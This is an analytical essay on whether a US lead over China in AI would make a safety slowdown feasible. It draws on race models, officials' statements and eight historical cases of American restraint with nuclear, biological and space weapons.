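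Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can make a race more dangerous. In one of their examples, where enmity is low, both states always deploy their most powerful version of the technology if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 per cent, and neither ever does if it is above about 20 per cent. Reducing that chance from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore increase the overall risk. Larger improvements do reduce the overall risk, so time spent on safety is more likely to help if there is enough of it.

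### Effort in patent races

Economists studied how the gap between competitors affects their behaviour long before anyone modelled AI races. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader in a patent race works harder than the follower, and that efforts increase as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found much the same in a two-stage race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, describes a race in which the other firms drop out once one is far enough ahead.

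This gives the argument some support, since a leader that is far ahead eases off. But the patent races in these models carry no risk of disaster. The leader eases off because it needs less effort to win, and it could put the effort it saves into anything, not necessarily safety. It also still works harder than the follower, which tends to preserve or widen its lead.

Experiments in which people play such races for money only partly agree with the theory. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with Uncertainty: A Patent Race Experiment*, found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were slightly behind, and that the gap mostly did not affect investment in the way the theory predicted. Kassab and Xie (2025) found that players tried hardest when tied, leaders tried less hard, and followers tried least, which is closer to the theory.

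### What happens when the follower catches up

In most of these models the race ends when somebody wins, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) it goes on indefinitely. Each of two firms earns profits that rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, while safety research advances at a steady speed. A disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

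A leader in this model may slow down, but it expects the follower to catch up, after which both develop at the speed of safety research. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the follower does then. In one example, the leader gains by slowing down if the follower will also slow down. If the follower will keep racing, the leader races too, because racing is worth slightly more to it (0.3448) than giving up its lead for a brief period of safety (0.3396).

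Whether the firms slow down also depends on the level of risk. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' maximum speed, *α* the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and *β* the rate at which it shrinks with the rival's. The firms can't sustain a slowdown if the risk from racing is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and constant racing isn't stable if the risk is above (1 − *g*)*α*. Between these thresholds, whether they race or slow down depends on what each firm expects of the other. The size of the lead doesn't appear in these conditions, although it affects when a leader stops to wait.

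In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, stopping is permanent and firms may doubt that their rivals will ever stop. If the firms trust each other too little, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

### Affording caution and wanting it

The formula *s* = *Δ/e* describes only how cautious a leader can be without losing the race. The leader also has to want that caution, which means preferring the extra safety to the benefits of arriving sooner. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team knows a complete lack of precautions would lead to certain disaster, and that a team gains nothing by winning early or by a wide margin. The leader in their model therefore has no reason to use its lead for anything but safety.

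A small change to their model separates the two. Suppose the leader thinks the probability of disaster without precautions is *q*, and that the delay needed for complete safety would cost it a share *k* of the prize, through lost revenue or a later military advantage. Its expected payoff from winning is then

1 − *q*(1 − *s*) − *ks*

Going from no safety to complete safety adds *q* to this payoff and subtracts *k*. The leader therefore takes all the safety its lead allows if *q* is larger than *k*, and none if *q* is smaller. A longer lead raises the limit on safety but doesn't affect whether the leader takes any. For example, a leader who puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent and the loss from delay at 20 per cent of the prize will race whether its lead is two months or two years.

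The preprint on superintelligence reaches the same result. A leader with a lead of 0.2 will pause if it thinks a catastrophe would be three times as bad as winning would be good, but will race if it thinks a catastrophe would be only as bad as winning would be good. Roussel and colleagues treat how bad a catastrophe would be as known. They accept that governments act on what they believe, but leave differing beliefs to future work.

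How cautious the leader can be also depends on how dangerous the follower thinks it is to cut precautions. In the example with a gap of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader could maintain a safety level of 0.8 without losing because the follower was afraid to cut its own precautions. If the follower thought the chance of disaster with no precautions was only 50 per cent, it would drop them all to win, and the leader could then maintain a level of only 0.4.

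All of this depends on how big the prize is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says a key question is whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage, and warns that officials who can't accept falling behind might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. A smaller prize makes caution easier. In the preprint's example, halving the winner's advantage lowers the leader's threshold for pausing from 1.35 to 0.18. So people who think the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world have the strongest reason to want a lead but the weakest reason to use it to slow down. If AI instead brings a series of smaller prizes, such as revenue from each new model, every delay causes an immediate loss, which raises *k*.

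Real leaders also don't know exactly how far ahead they are. Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the American frontier range from three to eight months. If complete safety takes 18 months and enmity is at its maximum, those leads correspond to safety levels of 0.17 and 0.44. A leader who planned for eight months and had only three would finish five months behind a follower who took no precautions, so a cautious planner might assume the shorter lead and do less safety work. Fudenberg and Koh find that a slowdown is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because one could build up a lead before the other noticed. Armstrong and colleagues find that ignorance makes a race safer, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't secretly speed up later.

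The models of international races treat each country as a single player. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the United States is many players, including parties that think about the next presidential election. A president may suffer all the political damage from a delay, while the disaster it prevented might have come only under a successor. The companies also race each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an illustrative model in which three competing companies take 18 months to get through the most dangerous stage of development, compared with 69 months under a common rule. If only one company slows down, the risk falls much less than if all three do. The companies in the model would race just as fast if China had no AI industry.

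## Whether a lead is ever felt to be large enough

A country can be far enough ahead to slow down and still not feel that it is. People in Washington told Qian that a bigger lead would make the United States more comfortable with pacing, but they could not say how big it had to be. She concluded from the policies on offer that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". These were informal conversations on one trip, so they don't show how common the attitude is. But if it is common, chip controls could add months to the lead without making a slowdown more likely.

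### Worries that test scores don't settle

Chinese models have consistently been months behind on Epoch AI's index, yet people still say that China is catching up or about to win. Qian thinks many of them are still reacting to the shock of DeepSeek's releases in early 2025. They suspect that China has some other advantage that will soon speed it up, or that it does so well at everything else that America can't risk its one advantage. She calls these worries the "but China" bundle. They cover both what goes into AI (talent, electricity and data) and what happens once a model exists (sales, the use of open-weight models and adoption across the economy). She judges each advantage by whether it could change who has the best models during a slowdown.

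On talent, people point to China's many science graduates and to researchers who have returned from America, such as Moonshot's chief executive. Qian replies that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and leading Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones.

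China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it. More importantly, AI also needs advanced chips and memory, which China lacks. Cheap electricity helps China run less efficient chips, but it can't make up for not having better ones.

Some people worry that surveillance and closed platforms give Chinese companies more data to train on. Raw data matters mostly in pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, and Chinese platforms rarely share data with one another, so both countries' companies pre-train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. Progress at the frontier also comes increasingly from post-training, which needs more specialised data. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training will take up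 55 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute by late 2026, up from about 5 per cent in early 2024, while pre-training's share will fall from 67 to 7 per cent.

These replies work well against the claim that China would overtake the US during a delay of a few months, but less well against worries about the next several years. The 87 researchers had already reached America by 2019, whereas 80,000 Hours says that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China and that a growing number now stay there to work. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* warns that the Trump administration could squander the lead by pushing Chinese researchers out of the country. Electricity would matter more if China could make enough good chips. Choyleva, in *China is betting on spreading AI*, describes reports that a state-backed company began producing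 China's first advanced chipmaking machines of their type in July, though they are still one level below the best Dutch ones. Anyone who wants to spend three to five years widening the lead before slowing down has to take these trends seriously.

Adoption is harder to dismiss because some people think it is the real competition. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) argues that Beijing promotes cheap models that anyone can download because it thinks the country with the most powerful model may not be the dominant AI power. Choyleva cites an estimate that DeepSeek's V4-Flash costs $0.03 per benchmark test, compared with $3.16 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, Graham Webster of Stanford suggests that both countries are ahead, since some tasks need a good model that users can run on their own computers without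 the developer's permission.

China's lead in adoption is doubtful. Microsoft's figures, as reported by The Wire China, suggest that only 16.3 per cent of people in China used a generative AI product in 2025. China Innovation Watch, a newsletter, puts the share at 42.8 per cent but still concludes that China is behind, because an American survey found 54.6 per cent. The American survey covered working-age adults, while the Chinese figure covers the whole population, so the two countries may be roughly level. China is more clearly behind in sales. According to 80,000 Hours, its six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

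Even if China were ahead in adoption, a six-month delay in training the next American model wouldn't make Chinese factories adopt AI faster. American companies might lose some customers, which is a reason to dislike a delay, but that concern is separate from the fear that China would build the most powerful system first.

### The same lead, opposite conclusions

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, continued to warn against too much regulation when his estimate of the US lead over China grew. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, he put the lead at three to six months and said that Chinese companies were "hot on our heels" (Fox News, *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*). He gave the same estimate that June and warned against excessive regulation (Alper, 2025, *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*). By June 2026 his estimate had risen to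 six to nine months, but he told Fox Business that "every month counts" and that strict regulation could make the US lose the race (*Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*).

Sacks was no more relaxed about a longer lead. In June 2025 he thought Nvidia was a year and a half to two years ahead of Huawei, its main Chinese rival, but said "we have to remain paranoid" (Fox Business, *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition*, 2025). Anthropic hopes tighter controls would produce a lead of about the same length in models.

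He has a reason unrelated to China for opposing a delay. In the 2026 interview he said there was very little evidence that AI would cause an imminent catastrophe, though he was open to seeing some. Someone who believes that has no reason to accept the drawbacks of a delay, however large the US lead.

80,000 Hours quotes Sacks's estimate but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Its presenter wants developers to make today's systems safe before building more powerful ones, even if that means slowing down, and argues that China keeps up only with American help. The presenter also notes that Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while in office, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every month counts. Noahpinion suggests that a comfortable US lead would also make China much more likely to cooperate on safety.

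Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described the American lead over China as large but has also warned about losing it. In May 2026 he said that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the US was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In a clip played in June on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), he said that China was "trailing substantially" and that America had to keep its lead. That same month he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

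Bessent's starkest remark came at a Breitbart News event on 8 September, when he said that if China were to pull away in AI, "nothing else would matter". Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* suggests that he was aiming the remark at Americans who oppose data centres near their homes. A few days later, in a passage quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. But Bessent was describing a China that had pulled ahead, so his remark doesn't imply that an American lead of four months is much worse than one of seven.

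Taken literally, though, Bessent's description makes every lead too small. If losing to China would make everything else worthless, it is always worth extending the lead to make losing less likely. But the same reasoning can favor a delay if losing control of AI would be equally bad. Suppose a delay raises the chance of losing to China by two percentage points but cuts the chance of losing control by five. Even someone who accepts Bessent's description should then want the delay. A longer lead would strengthen the case by reducing how much the delay raises the chance of losing to China.

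Some people also benefit when the lead feels small. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how companies have used the fear of China to win military contracts and resist regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Transformer accepts that some who make this argument believe it, but a company that wants lighter rules has the same reason to call the lead fragile whether it is six months or 12.

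A single release can also undo months of growing confidence. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 undercut American companies' claims to be months ahead, according to WBUR's *Is China winning the AI race, and should Americans care?* (2026). In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, Aqib Zakaria said that everyone in the American AI community was now "a little bit afraid", although the United States had been pulling further ahead. Government tests later put the model six months behind.

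### The missile gap

The United States has been ahead of a rival before without knowing it. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, which could carry a nuclear warhead to America, and launched the first satellite. Many Americans concluded that their country was falling behind in missiles. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) attributes the scare to the effect of these Soviet successes on analysts, politicians and the public, though it says that the intelligence agencies' estimates contributed.

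In December 1957 US intelligence expected the Soviets to have up to ten prototype ICBMs by mid-1959. In August 1958 it thought they could have 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. The Air Force's figures were higher. Analysts had little evidence, and Gresham, in an account for Warfare History Network, writes that the opinions of the rival armed services often took precedence over the CIA's more scholarly work. British analysts estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately from much the same raw intelligence, which suggests that the American errors came partly from assumptions.

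John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour. Soon after he took office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, studied satellite photographs and found no sign of a large Soviet force. More evidence arrived that summer, but according to the history site Weapons and Warfare, it clashed so badly with expectations that the intelligence agencies did not change their estimates at once. In September 1961 they made a "sharp downward revision", to between 10 and 25 launchers (*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, Office of the Historian, 1961). The Soviets actually had about four, and the Americans had dozens.

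Kennedy sped up American missile programmes early in 1961, and the build-up continued after the gap had vanished. By 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs and 656 submarine missiles. McNamara said that year that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. In 1961 he knew that the Soviets had few missiles, but he did not know how many they would build.

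The comparison with AI is imperfect because the Americans of 1958 thought they were behind, while Sacks and Bessent both say the US is ahead. The years after September 1961 are more relevant, because American leaders then knew they had a large lead and kept adding to it. Missiles take years to build, so it was reasonable to prepare for what the Soviets might do next. Officials who expect China to get more chips could make the same argument today.

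### When the leader is overconfident

Intelligence agencies can also underestimate a rival. The CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. In the mid-1960s American analysts repeatedly underestimated how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would build, and by about 1970 it had more than the United States. A government that remembers these mistakes will want a larger lead than its best estimate of what it needs.

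The follower may also hide its progress. According to the CIA's 1968 history, the Soviets did everything in their power to keep missile data from the Americans. Chinese AI progress is easier to observe for now, because Chinese companies release their best models quickly and anyone can test them. That could change if Beijing told the companies to keep new models secret. Outsiders already have trouble counting the chips these companies rent abroad.

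Perhaps the best reason to want a wide lead is that losing could be irreversible. Noahpinion describes a scenario in which China is so far ahead that it could hack American banks and erase people's savings while its own AI blocked any retaliation. Nuclear weapons never gave either side that protection. The risk of permanently falling behind in AI is more serious than the money wasted on an unnecessary missile. It justifies a safety margin, but not an unlimited one, because losing control of AI might be permanent too.

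A larger lead could also make the United States less secure. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead "could look like a closing window" to Beijing. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort.

### A threshold fixed in advance

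Nobody can say how far ahead is far enough without first saying how long a delay they want. After that, a rough answer is easy to calculate:

lead needed = delay × (1 − *f*) + error + reserve

Here *f* is the follower effect, the share of the delay that also slows China. The error is how much the measured lead might overstate the true one, and the reserve is the lead that should remain after the delay. The next table assumes an error of three months and a reserve of two months.

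| Training delay | Lead needed if China doesn't slow | Lead needed if half the delay passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 6.5 months | 5.8 months |
| 90 days | 8 months | 6.5 months |
| One year | 17 months | 11 months |
| Two years | 29 months | 17 months |

On these assumptions, a lead of about seven months is already enough for a six-week delay, or for a 90-day delay if the lead shrinks by only half that time.

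No prominent participant in the debate appears to have proposed how large a lead should be before a slowdown begins. Under Amodei's rule, a slowdown can't last longer than the lead, but the rule doesn't set when one should start. Aschenbrenner writes of a lead of a year or two and Anthropic of one of 12 to 24 months, but neither pairs it with a promise to slow down once the lead exists.

A published threshold for the size of the lead would make it harder to keep demanding a slightly larger one. Qian fears that without a threshold, "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. A number would at least let outsiders check whether the US had reached it. Supporters of export controls would also have to say what they would do once the US got there.

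But a threshold would be hard to apply. Evaluators' estimates for the same model can differ by several months, so the choice of evaluator could largely determine whether the threshold was met. If a wide enough lead triggered an American slowdown, Chinese companies would have a reason to hold back their best models and appear further behind. The gap has also swung between four and 14 months since 2023, so a 12-month threshold would have been met when the gap was widest and missed later. Averaging several evaluators' estimates over a year would smooth out these swings, but it would also delay the reaction if China suddenly sped up.

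## American restraint in earlier strategic technologies

Nobody has said how long an American lead in AI would have to be before a slowdown should begin. But the United States has led the world in other dangerous technologies, and in eight cases since 1945 its officials or scientists seriously considered holding back. They did so in five, but they usually gave up something they didn't much want or could give up without losing their lead.

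### The atomic monopoly

Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 until August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, found that many US officials expected to keep the monopoly for years and to stay ahead in any later arms race. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb programme, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Many policymakers were so confident that they opposed building a system to detect Soviet tests.

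The United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. In March 1946 a State Department group that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed a United Nations agency that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The Americans would hand over their bombs in stages. In June Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman had appointed to negotiate, presented a harsher version. The Baruch Plan removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters and began with a survey of Soviet resources. The Americans could have quit after the survey with valuable information, having given up very little.

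The Soviets proposed instead that every country destroy its bombs within three months, with no inspections. Truman refused to "throw away our gun" until he was sure that others couldn't arm themselves, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. The American plan had failed by early 1947.

Neither side slowed its weapons work during the talks. A few weeks after Baruch's speech, the American military tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace warned Truman in a letter, reproduced by History Matters, that these tests and the continued production of bombs made American talk of peace look insincere.

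In October 1946, Richard Tolman, a physicist who advised Baruch, wrote a secret memo on whether the United States should stop making bombs while it negotiated. He advised against it, as Wellerstein (2012) describes in *The “Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture” (1946)*. Tolman argued that the Soviets would say production was continuing in secret or that the Americans already had plenty of bombs, and that restarting production later would seriously damage international relations.

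The United States had no assembled atomic weapons through 1947, only the parts for them, and Wellerstein thinks a halt would not have changed much militarily if the production of nuclear material had continued. Tolman's first objection would also apply to AI, because Beijing would have trouble checking an American company's claim that it had stopped training a model.

Officials who expected a short American lead in atomic weapons were keener on restraint than those who expected a long one. Groves thought the Soviets were far behind and opposed international control. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime science, advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, which turned out to be about right. They wanted to share scientific information and set up international inspections. Officials have more reason to trade a lead for concessions if they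 expect to lose it soon.

Confidence in the American lead may also have made a preventive attack on the Soviet Union less likely. Several generals and writers wanted to attack before the Soviets could build a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that overconfidence in the lead weakened support for this, and talk of preventive war grew after the first Soviet test. But the United States kept building bombs despite its lead, going from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949.

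An American pause probably wouldn't have stopped the Soviets either. Historians believe Stalin was committed to having his own bomb and unlikely to accept any international control.

### The hydrogen bomb

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, surprised most American intelligence and military planners. The Atomic Energy Commission then asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing atomic bombs. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, gave the project a better than even chance of success within five years, but no member supported making it a high priority.

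Six members wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build the hydrogen bomb. The other two who signed opinions, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted it to invite other countries to join the pledge. Both groups cited the American lead in ordinary atomic bombs to answer the objection that the Soviets might go ahead anyway. They argued that the existing stockpile would be enough to retaliate if the Soviets ever used a hydrogen bomb. Fermi and Rabi added that the United States could probably detect a Soviet test.

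The committee thought the United States was already strong enough to give up the most dangerous weapon, which is very close to the argument that a lead gives a country time for caution. But its members didn't want to slow down everywhere. The same report recommended urgent studies of how to produce more nuclear material and greater efforts to develop atomic weapons for the battlefield.

Truman rejected the advice on 31 January 1950. He had asked three officials to study the question. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, opposed the bomb, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson wanted it, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson began undecided. According to Oxford University Press, they met with Truman for seven minutes, and he had already made up his mind. He said publicly, as quoted by the Nuclear Museum, that he was responsible for making sure the country could defend itself against any possible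 aggressor.

The timing of American work on the hydrogen bomb partly supports the argument that a lead allows caution. Scientists had worked on the bomb at low priority for years, mainly because they had no working design and atomic bombs came first. When the Soviets caught up in atomic bombs, it became much harder for a president to keep it that way. The shrinking lead seems to have made the United States less cautious, but technical problems explain the slow start better than caution does.

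The Soviets would probably have pursued a hydrogen bomb whatever Truman decided. Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* describes a September 1945 proposal by a Soviet physicist to use atomic bombs to start fusion. By June 1948, a group that included Andrei Sakharov was working on a design, according to sakharov.space.

The United States might have kept its lead even if it had waited. It tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviets tested a smaller weapon that relied partly on fusion in August 1953, and a full two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955. Given those dates, the Americans could have started two years later and still had the full-scale weapon first. In November 1952 they also tested an ordinary atomic bomb about 30 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which supports the committee's claim that they had an adequate substitute. But Truman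 couldn't have known the Soviet timetable, and the Soviets may have learned from studying the American tests.

### Nuclear tests

In 1958 the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons, even though it valued the tests. Both sides used them to improve their warheads, and the Americans thought they were ahead. In March, just after finishing a large series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would suspend testing. In April James Killian, President Eisenhower's science adviser, told him that a halt would preserve for a few years a technical advantage that the country would otherwise lose. In August Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the end of October, when talks on a permanent ban would begin.

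Both countries hurried to finish more tests first. In a passage of his memoirs reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), Sakharov recalls visiting Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme, that September. Sakharov brought proposals that included new ways to study parts of a weapon without a full test. Kurchatov broadly agreed, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did not, and the Soviets tested until early November. After that, neither country exploded a nuclear weapon for almost three years.

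Public pressure mattered a great deal, and parents could understand the danger of fallout without having an opinion about warhead design. In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test made the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill, and scientists later found radioactive strontium from tests in milk and children's teeth.

The moratorium ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviets started testing again. They carried out more than 50 explosions in about two months, including the largest ever. Preparing so many tests takes a long time, so they had probably begun while they were still negotiating. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later but took until April 1962 to restart a full series in the atmosphere. Opponents of an AI pause worry that a rival would likewise use the pause to prepare and then move first.

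In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They continued to test underground, where explosions were harder to detect. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate that the treaty would help prolong American superiority, because the United States had more experience of underground testing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that the country kept up a vigorous underground programme.

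Of the eight cases, this one best supports the idea that a country restrains itself because it is ahead. Killian and McNamara both used the American lead as an argument for a ban, but they expected the ban to protect that lead by holding the Soviets back too. In the AI argument, the United States would have to slow down even if China kept going, which would shorten the American lead.

### Multiple warheads

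In the late 1960s American engineers developed missiles that carried several nuclear warheads, each aimed at a different target. These warheads were called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016), a history based on American archives, describes MIRVs as a cheap way to double or triple the number of warheads without building new missile sites.

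They also made it more tempting to attack first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires everything can destroy only 500 silos. If each carries three, about 670 missiles can destroy all 1,000 silos, leaving the attacker with about 330. In a crisis, both sides would worry about losing their missiles if they waited.

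The United States first flight-tested MIRVs in August 1968, years ahead of the Soviets. A ban would have been relatively easy to verify then, because satellites and radar could monitor flight tests. Once the missiles were in their silos, only inspectors on the ground could count the warheads on each one, and the Soviets refused to let inspectors in. The best time to stop was therefore before either side had finished testing, but stopping then would have meant the United States giving up its advantage.

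Gerard Smith, the head of the US arms control agency, proposed in 1969 that both sides "stop where we are". His agency predicted that by 1978 the Soviets could put up to eight warheads on each of their largest missiles. At eight each, 400 of those missiles would carry 3,200 warheads, about three for every American silo. Two of the staff of Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, came to support the proposal. But Nixon forbade Smith to make it to the Soviets, and said privately that MIRVs (multiple warheads on one missile that can each hit a different target) were the only issue on which he really wanted to hold the line.

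Congress also pressed for restraint. The Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging an immediate suspension of new deployments. In April 1970 the administration offered a ban, but Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger designed it to fail. The proposal required inspections on Soviet soil and banned testing and deployment but not production. The Americans could therefore have kept making a weapon they had already tested, while the Soviets couldn't have tested theirs. The Soviets responded by proposing to ban production and deployment but allow testing.

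The SALT I arms agreement of May 1972 did not limit MIRVs, missiles that carry several separately targeted warheads. *Special SALT Brief* (1972), an American briefing note, presented this as an advantage because the agreement interrupted Soviet programmes without affecting American ones. The agreement allowed the Soviets 2,347 long-range missiles and the Americans 1,710, but by the White House's count the American missiles carried about 5,900 warheads to the Soviets' 3,700.

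That advantage didn't last. The Soviets began deploying MIRVs in 1974, four years after the Americans, and added about 500 warheads a year to their land-based missiles. According to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles with multiple warheads could have destroyed the most accurate American land-based missiles in a surprise attack.

Kissinger told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully. His aide William Hyland later called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of the talks and said it had harmed American security. Michael Krepon thinks Kissinger was not being candid, because everyone involved had known what the consequences would be (*Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age*, Arms Control Wonk, 2016).

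Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, defended the decision in 1985, writing that MIRVs were the only feasible answer to a growing Soviet threat when many in Congress were hostile to defence spending. The Soviets were building 200 to 300 new missiles a year during the talks. Officials who looked at missiles saw the Soviets overtaking the United States, while those who looked at warheads or technology saw an American lead. Similarly, people who judge AI by adoption now disagree about China with those who judge it by test scores.

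It isn't clear that a ban was possible. Hyland doubted that Nixon could have forced one on the Pentagon and then persuaded the Soviets to accept it. The Soviets had rejected an American offer in 1964 of a freeze that would have left them permanently behind, and they wanted to reach parity before negotiating. This behaviour matches the prediction in a preprint by Roussel and colleagues that a follower is less willing to join a pause the further behind it is. But Nixon never found out whether the Soviets would have agreed to stop in 1969.

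### Biological weapons

In November 1969, the month the arms talks with the Soviets began, Nixon gave up biological weapons. The United States had worked on them since the Second World War and had one of the most advanced programmes in the world. Nixon ended all of it except defensive research and ordered the military to destroy its stocks, without asking other countries for anything in return.

Nixon didn't give up much by renouncing biological weapons. They act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them. His advisers believed that nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. They also feared that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction, which would weaken the advantage the United States got from its expensive ones. Protests over chemical weapons added pressure, especially after thousands of sheep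 died near an Army testing ground in Utah in 1968.

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspections. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Moscow blamed tainted meat and admitted the truth only in 1992. The United States never restarted its own programme, even after it learned that the Soviets had cheated.

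In 1969, President Nixon made opposite decisions about biological weapons and MIRVs, although the United States had a strong position in both and faced the same rival, the Soviet Union. He gave up biological weapons, which his generals could do without, even though he couldn't check whether the Soviets would do the same. He kept MIRVs, which the generals wanted, even though satellites could have monitored a ban on testing them. The value of each weapon explains the difference much better than the size of the US lead does.

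### Research on genes and viruses

Scientists themselves started the pause in recombinant DNA research, which involves joining genes from different organisms. American laboratories had pioneered the technique, and some researchers worried that it could create bacteria that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues around the world to put off the riskiest experiments. As far as anyone knows, scientists in the West complied. In February 1975 participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned into guidelines in 1976.

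This did delay research, and the time went to safety work. But it covered only a few types of experiment and lasted about seven months, and nobody saw the research as a race with the Soviet Union. American scientists didn't know that the Soviet government was starting to apply the same science to biological weapons. The danger also proved smaller than scientists had feared, so the NIH relaxed its rules within a few years.

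The government imposed the second pause, on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or more deadly to learn how a pandemic might start. In 2014, dozens of workers at federal laboratories may have been exposed to live anthrax, and an employee found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals. The pause affected about 20 existing projects, though officials later exempted some. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such proposals.

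The United States was the largest funder of this research, but other countries were under no pressure to match the pause, and the government could only ask privately funded scientists to join. Many virologists disliked the pause, but few people outside the field had anything to lose from it. The experiments had no important military use for the United States, and no company was selling a product that depended on them.

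### Anti-satellite missiles

In April 2022 the Biden administration promised not to destroy satellites in missile tests. Russia had blown up one of its own satellites five months earlier, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris and forcing astronauts on the International Space Station to take shelter. The United States has more satellites than any other country and so has the most to lose from debris.

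The United States gave up very little by pledging not to destroy satellites in missile tests. Its military had already done so in 1985 and 2008, and under the pledge it could still keep such missiles, improve them and test them without hitting anything. Dozens of countries made the same promise, and in December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 for a resolution in support, with Russia and China voting against.

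The pledge resembles a release delay in AI more than a training delay, because the United States kept the capability.

### Why the United States held back in some cases

A lead alone can't explain these decisions, because the United States was ahead in all eight cases and held back in only five. A larger lead didn't produce more restraint, either. The United States had its clearest lead during its atomic monopoly and gave up nothing. At most, these cases suggest that a shrinking lead is dangerous. Truman approved the hydrogen bomb after the Soviets caught up in atomic bombs, and Kennedy built more missiles after the false alarm over a missile gap.

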